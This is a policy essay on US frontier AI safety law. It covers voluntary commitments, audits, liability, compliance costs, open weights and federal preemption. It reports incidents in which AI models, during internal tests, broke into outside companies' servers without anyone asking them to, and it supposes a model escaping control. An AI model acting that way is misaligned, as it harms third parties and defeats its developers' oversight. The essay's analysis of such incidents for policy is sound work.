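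Most of the response was voluntary. OpenAI published a technical report in late August and promised stricter isolation and monitoring. According to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), the White House invited the main developers to discuss a voluntary cybersecurity testing framework, and a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

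Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after SB 53 failed to cover the OpenAI break-in, he called settling for the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI itself asked the state to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

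The incidents offer some support for voluntary safeguards, but they don't show that voluntary safeguards are enough. OpenAI went public within two days of noticing the problem, and its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The failures also don't look much like the payoff table, since no developer gains on a rival by letting a model break into a stranger's servers, and at Anthropic and Meta the cause was a configuration error. But the companies already had good selfish reasons to contain their models, and Anthropic still took about three months to discover the April intrusion. Under a legal duty to check test runs routinely, it might have caught the intrusion sooner, whatever the cause.

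### An accord with deadlines

The White House accord that six companies signed in September responds partly to these events. It asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing", but that the text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

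The accord changed little for some signatories. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. The accord may matter more at Google and Meta, since in July the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to establish audits.

The September text set no dates, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

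The accord's dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord also doesn't require their findings to be published. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises come with public proof of compliance, and the accord repeats the earlier mistake of not requiring it.

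### Liability, insurance and reputation

A legislature that distrusts detailed safety rules can change the payoffs in other ways. It only has to ensure that skipping the safeguards loses a company more than the one point it gains.

Liability does this by letting victims sue. One advantage is that officials don't have to know what a good safeguard looks like, because the developer knows its own models and can spend where spending helps most. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that one case where liability works badly is when the harm is greater than the injurer can pay for. Suppose that skipping a $50 million safeguard adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damages are $100 million, so a company that could pay the full $10 billion would buy the safeguard. A company worth $2 billion can lose only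 $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million, and it would skip the safeguard because the safeguard costs more than that.

Shavell's other worry was that injurers may never be sued. Two of Anthropic's three announced victims did not know that anyone had broken in, and people can't sue over harm they don't know about. A liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois would further weaken the threat of a lawsuit.

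Compulsory insurance would help with the company worth $2 billion, because the insurer would pay the larger claims and could charge careless developers more. But insurers price risk from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. One disaster might also produce claims against many policyholders at once. Requiring insurance is itself a mandatory rule, though it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and its insurer.

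Concern for their reputation can push companies to adopt safeguards without a law. Business customers may well prefer a careful supplier, and public grades can embarrass a careless one. This pressure works best for faults that customers notice. Safeguards against a biological attack are largely invisible to customers, and most of the people they protect are not customers.

### Who checks the auditor?

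Private verification is meant to show outsiders safeguards they cannot see for themselves. A specialist firm can revise its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and it can examine material that a company would not publish. The weakness is that the company being checked usually picks and pays the firm.

In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there in which they assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were far more truthful and that their plants cut pollution. The state already required the audits, so the experiment is evidence about how to run audits, not about whether companies would volunteer for them. But under the White House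 deadlines, each AI company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

Outside experts also make mistakes. In Meta's case, Irregular made the configuration error and described it as the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic had carried out its review of past test runs with Irregular.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters, with very different results. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives see how their plants compare, but the public does not. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political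 scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO considerable credit for making the industry safer.

Chemical companies launched their Responsible Care program in the US in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to endorse a set of principles and codes. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed these, and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

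*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and by some measures more slowly.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later found, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), that the program did reduce accidents at members' plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the owner's plant as well as the neighborhood, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, voluntary programs work best for safeguards that companies already have their own reasons to want.

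INPO's great advantage was the federal regulator behind it. INPO's inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then condemned the utility's management in a letter, and the top executives soon left. The industry's insurer also took INPO's grades into account, so a bad inspection could cost a utility money. The utilities were mostly regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to a rival.

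The six signatories of the White House accord resemble the nuclear utilities in some ways. There are few of them, and a disaster at one would bring public anger and new rules on them all. Their accord, which includes outside auditors and board reviews, is also stricter than Responsible Care was at the start. But the signatories compete fiercely, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows that competition can lead a company to drop a promise. No agency can shut down a signatory's model for failing an audit, either. The July FRONTIER Act would come closer to the nuclear arrangement, because a federal regulator would back its private verifiers.

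## Are the rules too costly, or aimed at the wrong target?

Even where voluntary promises fall short, a law can do more harm than good. Opponents of the frontier bills make five arguments for this: compliance costs too much; start-ups and open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, suffer most; the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development; the risks are too uncertain to legislate on; and rules let China take the lead. Most of the best-known versions of these arguments date from 2024 and concern SB 1047, which was much stricter than the laws that states have since enacted. Some were fair criticism of that bill but apply poorly to the later laws.

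### What compliance costs

According to Axios (2025), Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) believes mandatory disclosure would be "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups. In a letter against SB 1047, a16z (2024) argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups have to hire outside counsel, but it gave no figure for the cost.

The available figures are poor. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, collected several in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). The most relevant concern a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Three business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, objected that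 this was far too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

None of those figures covers an audit. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* gives an itemized guess at that cost. The document is unsigned, and someone produced it with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from an earlier and stricter text of New York's law.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | First-year burden per company |
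|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Quarterly reports | 333 hours, if 15 companies share the work |
| Chief executive of Pundi X, a crypto payments company | Quarterly reports | $570,000 to $815,500 |
| ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, prompted by Rinehart | Quarterly reports | 280, 380 and 1,140 hours |
| Claude, prompted by an unnamed user | Safety framework | 400 to 600 hours |
| Same | Incident reports | 100 to 150 hours |
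| Same | Third-party audit, without the auditor's fee | 300 to 400 hours |
| Same | Everything in the early New York text | 2,100 to 2,800 hours |

The department's figure is less reliable than it looks. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, and if only five had, each would have faced 1,000 hours.

Still, even the highest estimate is small beside these companies' revenue. At $500 an hour, a plausible rate for a good outside lawyer, 2,800 hours would cost $1.4 million. That is 0.28% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer. For Anthropic, whose annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026 according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, it is about 0.003%. If an auditor charged another $5 million, the smaller company's total would be about 1.3% of its revenue. Some of this spending isn't new.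 When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) argued that the bill would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did.

A better cost objection is that rules can delay new models. If a rule postponed a model by 30 days and a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on that model, the delay could cost the company up to $386 million, more than 250 times the cost of the paperwork. None of the three state laws imposes a waiting period, but the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act could easily create one. A legislator should therefore give the cost objection little weight against a reporting law and much more against a licensing law.

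OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit law, SB 315. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer inferred from this that neither expects compliance to be onerous. That seems right, since a company that expected an audit to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars would be unlikely to endorse the law. But an endorsement only shows that a company expects to gain more than it loses. The gain could be public goodwill, or a model it finds tolerable for a later federal law.

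The endorsements aren't evidence of how the rules would affect smaller firms, which the law exempts. The same $1.4 million would be 14% of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million a year. American Innovators Network, a group that a16z backs, opposed the Illinois bill. The advocacy arm of Leading the Future, which a16z also backs, supported the bill after it passed.

### Start-ups and the lesson of Europe's privacy law

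Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at a16z, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law. SB 1047 was supposed to avoid this problem by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its letter, a16z replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised more than that. This reply is weak because a start-up can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model.

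The letter had a better point about modified models. The draft set no minimum cost for modified copies of a covered model, so a start-up that adapted a larger company's model could have fallen under the law. Legislators then added a $10 million threshold and dropped the criminal penalty for perjury, which the firm had also complained about. Andrew Ng acknowledged both changes in a Time article but still opposed the bill.

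In the laws that passed, the revenue test protects start-ups better than the compute test does. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends an earlier version of California's law, cites expert estimates that a training run at the compute threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. An early-stage company can't afford that, but a well-funded start-up might. If it did, and its revenue stayed below $500 million, its main duty in California would be to publish a short report on each new frontier model. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that developers of base models disclose who built the model, its release date, intended uses, languages, input and output types, and license terms. That is close to what California already requires of smaller frontier developers, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

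The best evidence that technology rules can hurt small producers comes from Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organizations handle personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

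The fall in new apps matters because nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer eventual hits. To estimate the loss, the economists built a model of supply and demand in the app market and compared its long-run state with and without the GDPR. With the law, both app use and the benefit to consumers were about a third lower. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions, though an effect this large would probably survive many objections to the method. The study didn't try to put a value on the privacy that people gained.

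The GDPR study doesn't carry over well to SB 53. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a hobbyist with a free app. SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so hobbyists and nearly all start-ups are exempt from those duties. The study is better evidence against broad AI laws with no exemption for small firms. It also gives legislators a reason not to lower the revenue threshold later without a good argument.

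Small firms could still suffer indirectly, because many build on larger companies' models. If a law led those companies to stop publishing their models, small firms would lose a cheap input even though the law didn't cover them.

### Models that anyone can download

Meta made this argument against SB 1047. In a letter, it complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that without open-source AI, Meta would be fine "but AI start-ups will just die". The Nation (2024) quoted him in an article defending the bill. Senator Wiener replied to Meta that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-sourcing.

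Wiener was right that the bill contained no ban, but one version of it could have had the same effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which research shows easily removes its safety training. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that SB 1047 could have required Meta to certify that even modified versions posed no unreasonable risk. Meta might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. House Science Committee Democrats predicted the same response in a letter to Wiener.

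Some of the bill's supporters accepted this. They argued that a developer shouldn't publish a model unless it can show that the model would be safe in strangers' hands. That position is coherent for a model known to be capable of helping someone kill thousands of people, but it is much harder to defend when that capability is only a possibility, given how much researchers and small companies gain from open weights.

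The enacted laws mostly avoid the problem because they don't hold a developer responsible for every later modification. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. The objection could return if Congress adopts a rule like the MONITOR Act's, under which an official would have to approve each release. That official would have good reason to refuse a release that can't be reversed.

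### Should the law govern uses or models?

In Time, Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer can't control which, so he argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Perault compared AI to a hammer, saying that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but has no special rules for making them. The a16z letter added that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

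For many harms this is clearly right. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a polite email in the style of a company's finance director, then sends it to a junior accountant with an $80,000 invoice and new bank details. The developer sees only a request for a business email, one of millions that day. Refusing such requests would annoy honest customers and barely slow the criminal, who could write the email unaided. The bank sees a large first payment to an unfamiliar account, and can hold the money while someone calls the company. Legislators who want to reduce this kind of fraud should start with the bank's duties.

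Even with fraud, pursuing each case individually can stop working at a large enough scale. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that if AI agents carried out 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next. A developer that runs the agents on its own servers may be able to spot the pattern and stop it.

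Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can give expert help with making a dangerous virus. The model refuses such requests, but someone with a few good computers downloads it and trains the refusals away. From then on, no company sees what the user asks. The site that hosted the weights can delete only its own copy. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, but that helps only if the user buys from a firm that screens. The law against biological weapons still applies, but the threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to die, and a conviction would come too late for the victims. Whoever decided to publish the weights was the last person who could reliably have prevented the misuse, so a rule has to apply before publication to do much good.

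The motor analogy fails here because a motor adds little to a bomb-maker's abilities, whereas this model supplies the part that is hard to get. Governments regulate how companies make and sell some general-purpose goods, such as explosives, when misuse would do enough harm. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but warned that this could change with later models.

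A rule about uses also misses harm that involves no user. In January 2026 LeCun argued that governments should regulate the deployment of AI but not its research and development, according to the CFA Institute (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face six months later began in an internal test, and nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack anyone.

Rules about uses are not always the lighter option, either. Ball warns that they can spread paperwork to firms throughout the economy. One example is California's privacy rules on how businesses use software to make automated decisions. Rinehart reports that economists working for the state put first-year costs at about $835 million, and that the rules could cover as many as 52,326 businesses. If 15 frontier developers each spent $1.4 million complying with a law like New York's, the total would be $21 million. The privacy rules address different harms,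 so they may still be worth the higher cost. But a legislator who mainly wants to spare small businesses should hesitate before moving duties from a few developers to all of their customers.

a16z, the firm that argued most strongly for regulating only uses, has since softened its position. Its roadmap still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a federal office test the models themselves, regardless of how people later use them, for help with weapons of mass destruction and for the ability to evade human control.

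### Too early or too late?

In 2023 LeCun compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, Gizmodo reported. A year later he wrote that many supporters of SB 1047 had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. Meta objected in its letter that the bill assumed safety benchmarks that did not exist. House Science Committee Democrats similarly told California's Assembly speaker that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the available standards were "significantly underdeveloped".

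Four prominent academics disagreed. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they warned of severe risks from the next generation of models and called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Events have since weakened LeCun's argument, at least for cyberattacks. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used its Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Transformer. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two months later. No AI system has yet caused a mass-casualty attack, so the gravest risks these bills address are still forecasts. The complaint about missing standards has held up better. The state laws work around the lack of standards only by letting each developer write its own framework.

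How much this uncertainty should matter depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a reporting law costs the industry $21 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. The law pays for itself if the chance without it would be above 0.21% a year. Now suppose an approval regime costs $5 billion a year in delayed products. If it also cut the chance by a tenth, the chance without it would have to be at least 50% a year to justify the cost. If it halved the chance, the threshold would be 10%. Nobody knows the true probability, but a person could reasonably doubt that it is 10% and still think it is well above 0.21%.

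Acting too early can do harm that this arithmetic leaves out. Bad rules can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The a16z letter cites US export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would cover today's smartphones. If a rule delays a model that would have sped up the search for a cure, some patients will die waiting, and repealing the rule won't help them. Acting too late can also be hard to undo. A company may already have published the dangerous model, and businesses may have come to depend on products that legislators now want to restrict.

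Delay is the better choice when lawmakers expect to learn something soon that would change the rule, when little can go wrong in the meantime, and when they could act quickly if it did. For example, a legislature might sensibly wait a year for a reliable test of biological risk before requiring AI models to pass one. The same reasoning gives little support for postponing a duty to report incidents, because those reports are one of the ways lawmakers would learn what they are waiting to find out.

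### The race with China

Leading the Future has made competition with China central to its case. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it supports a national framework that helps win the race with China "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. In its 2024 letter, a16z warned that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that this was the worst time to add burdens.

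A safety rule could slow American developers by costing them money, delaying their models or driving them elsewhere. The estimates above suggest that the cost of the state laws is trivial. Delay could matter, since a long federal approval process might use up much of a lead that is only months long. The a16z letter noted that Apple and Meta had both held back AI products from the EU because of its regulations. That is decent evidence that companies will avoid a market whose rules they dislike, but a California company would find it harder to avoid its home state. About five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. It might have raised more without the law, but investors don't seem to have been put off.

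China shows that a country can regulate its AI developers and remain a serious competitor. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and in May 2026 it began requiring key employees at AI companies to get approval before traveling abroad. The assessments largely concern political content, so they are not evidence that China's government shares California lawmakers' concerns.

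Some safety rules would also help the United States keep its lead. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require developers to protect their model weights from theft. A rival that steals a model avoids the cost of developing one, so a company that neglects security may help China more than one that complies with reporting rules.

The China argument is strongest when it concerns open weights. a16z contends that regulatory uncertainty discourages American companies from publishing their models and pushes researchers and start-ups toward Chinese ones. If so, a strict American rule might leave the public little safer once criminals can download a comparable Chinese model instead. Until then, keeping the weights private gives others time to prepare. If the best American model is six months ahead, software companies have six months to fix the flaws it can find, and vaccine makers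 have six months to get ready. Whether that is worth the loss to American start-ups depends on how dangerous the model is, which somebody has to test before the company publishes it.

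## Should one national law replace state rules?

A company willing to accept one safety law may still object to a dozen from different states. The industry's main request to Congress has therefore been preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, even if Congress doesn't say so. A court will set the state law aside if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Lawyers call this conflict preemption. The industry wants express preemption, in which Congress lists the kinds of state law it displaces, including laws that a company could easily obey alongside the federal one.

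### Floors and ceilings

An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, New York's deadline survives, because states may require more than Congress does. If it is a ceiling, no state may set a deadline shorter than 15 days. A federal draft released in June 2026 set this 15-day deadline, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and would have displaced the state laws.

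A national law could bar states from setting stricter rules and still protect people better than any current state law does, for example by setting a 24-hour deadline. But only Congress could then correct a mistake in the law, and it acts slowly.

### The case for a single law

Supporters of preemption complain that state laws conflict. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, said at a December 1 panel that some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He also feared that states would define AI products differently and that small firms might withdraw from the most difficult states.

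Another complaint is that even compatible state laws can make a company send similar reports to several offices on different schedules. OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". A coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), called for temporary preemption because of "growing regulatory fragmentation".

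The third complaint is that state rules can be undemocratic. A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so one state's rule about how the model is built affects customers everywhere. A law passed in Illinois, which has about 4% of the US population, can therefore affect people in Texas, who have no say in it.

CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence of the cost of three laws on frontier models.

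### How different are the three state laws?

The complaint that state rules conflict is the easiest to check. The table lists the main differences in what California, New York and Illinois require of a large frontier developer. It draws mostly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote New York's law.

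| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the agency |
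| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Publish risk summaries in machine-readable form | No | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings | Yes | No | Yes |

These duties do not conflict, so a developer that follows the strictest rule in each row complies with all three laws. Latham & Watkins, a law firm with little reason to understate the need for compliance advice, expects existing programs to need "only modest adjustments" to meet the requirements the three states share.

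The state rules create some duplicate work, but not much. A developer could have to report one incident to four offices, and would file 12 internal-use summaries a year on the three-month schedule. Most of these could be copies of the same document. The states have also provided for a federal law that would make some of these filings unnecessary. New York's regulator may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. The Illinois General Assembly went further and let federal compliance count as compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires outside audits at least as strict as the act's.

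About 130 groups, including Public Citizen and the Service Employees International Union, made a similar point to congressional leaders in June 2026. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting" and asked Congress for a strong federal floor that states could build on.

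The groups are right that New York's and California's frontier laws align. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says New York's amendment brings the state "neatly into alignment with California". But the groups credit only state lawmakers for this. According to Terms.Law (2026), OpenAI pressed New York's governor to match California's law rather than exceed it, so the alignment partly reflects what a developer wanted.

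The claim that state laws do not conflict is weaker for AI law as a whole. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects, and some of those may well conflict. That is a reason to fix those particular conflicts, but little reason to displace three frontier laws that do not conflict.

State rules may not stay aligned, either. New York's regulator can write further rules, and three agencies may interpret the same wording differently. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. A state that required its own approval before release would affect national policy far more than one that required a report, since a company might delay a model everywhere while it waited for that state's decision.

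### From a blanket freeze to a federal floor

The first major attempt at preemption, in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, with no federal safety duties in return. Its sponsors put it in a budget bill, where Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee made federal broadband money conditional on complying with the freeze, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. A late compromise cut the ten years to five. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

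Supporters then tried to attach similar language to the annual defense bill, but the text Congress released on December 7, 2025, did not include it. Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject.

An executive order cannot displace state laws by itself, so this one told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

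In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act instead, and Schruers welcomed its proposal for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

The first serious bipartisan offer came on June 4, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate the models' use. In return, it would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors.

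The distinction between development and use was the weak point. The 130 groups argued that the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to, so a state rule about what a model may do becomes a rule about development. They overstated this somewhat, because a company can also filter a model's answers after training. But they were right to worry about lawsuits, because a state attorney general with a small budget might give up on a good case rather than spend years in court against a very rich company.

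Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, were among the groups that objected to its preemption clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

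The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. Its frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the midterm elections, Trahan revised the bill to make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the three major proposals before Congress (the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft) and found that none would override stronger state laws.

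None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, if every member voted. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Supporters of a ceiling therefore still have bargaining power, though much less than in 2025.

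### Two strategies for the states

While Congress debated, OpenAI and Anthropic developed different plans for the states. OpenAI's letter to California's governor came six weeks after the Senate vote. PYMNTS described it as a turnaround for a company that had long wanted a federal law to override state ones. OpenAI now wanted states to adopt matching rules. Lehane later called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they have in effect created a national standard that Congress can then adopt. He warned states against "policy creep", meaning extra duties that would turn the standard back into a patchwork.

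Anthropic wants later state laws to go further than earlier ones. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. In Massachusetts, the company supported language that would make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk and would have the attorney general enforce the requirement. But Anthropic's own draft federal bill would have displaced the main state laws on frontier models.

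Both companies backed the Illinois audit law, which fits either plan. Anthropic saw it as a step beyond New York's law. Lehane says the audits complement what California and New York had done, and now lists them among the elements other states should copy. If each new duty is added to that list once a state enacts it, copying also makes state laws stricter, but more slowly. The companies would disagree more sharply if a fourth state wanted auditors to judge whether a model was safe, because Lehane thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

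Anthropic's plan need not create a patchwork. If each state keeps the shared definitions and adds a duty, a developer can comply everywhere by following the strictest law. State laws would conflict if states changed the definitions, or gave an auditor in one state and an official in another the power to reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The rising price of a federal deal

Each state law increases the concessions needed to obtain a federal ceiling. In June 2025 no state had enacted a frontier safety law, so a member of Congress from Illinois could have voted for a weak federal standard without taking any such protection away from constituents. By late 2026 the same vote would have taken away a yearly audit, and the member would reasonably have wanted at least as much protection in return. Companies also have more reason to make concessions once several states have rules,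 because a single standard is then worth more to them.

The federal proposals became correspondingly stricter. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a national transparency standard in 2025 that could supersede state laws. The standard would mainly have required large developers to keep doing what they already did. The June 2026 draft added audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. In July, after Illinois enacted its law, the FRONTIER Act cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to the 72 hours that Illinois and New York allow. By November, the federal ceiling on state rules was gone.

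Companies and investors that held out for preemption without new duties may therefore have hurt themselves. If they had accepted something like Amodei's trade in 2025, they might now have a single national law with no compulsory audits. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that some industry groups also opposed the June draft. The revised bill lacks the three-year ceiling which that draft offered them.

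Mythos, the summer's break-ins and the Democrats' victory in November added to the pressure from state laws, and the companies would now have to concede more to get a national law that replaces state rules. They did gain something from the delay, having gone another year and a half without federal duties. If Trump blocks every bill until 2029, holding out may look shrewd. But states can keep legislating in the meantime, and any federal deal would then have to start from the laws they had passed.

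### A state that wants audits

If the June draft had become law on January 1, 2027, large developers would have had a year to hire a licensed auditor. Federal audits would therefore have been due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement was to begin. The federal audits would have been twice as frequent as the Illinois ones, and the auditors, like those under the later FRONTIER Act, would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate.

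Suppose that in March 2028 an auditor approves a developer's precautions, and a month later the developer's model escapes control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Suppose also that legislators in another state decide the federal auditors are too lenient and want a second audit with public findings.

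The developers would argue that such an audit regulates development, because the auditor would examine how they train and test their models. If a court agreed, the state could not enforce the law. The state also could not safely pass an audit law now to take effect when the ceiling expired in 2030, because the draft would have stopped states from "establishing" such laws as well as enforcing them.

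The legislators could instead write the law to make a published audit a condition of offering a frontier model in the state. The draft would have left states free to regulate how companies distribute and offer AI systems, so this version might survive, but only after a lawsuit. The state could also demand audits from companies that sell AI to its own agencies, since courts often give states more freedom as customers than as regulators. Its attorney general could request the federal audit reports and seek an injunction against a developer that broke the federal rules, but could not make the federal audits stricter.

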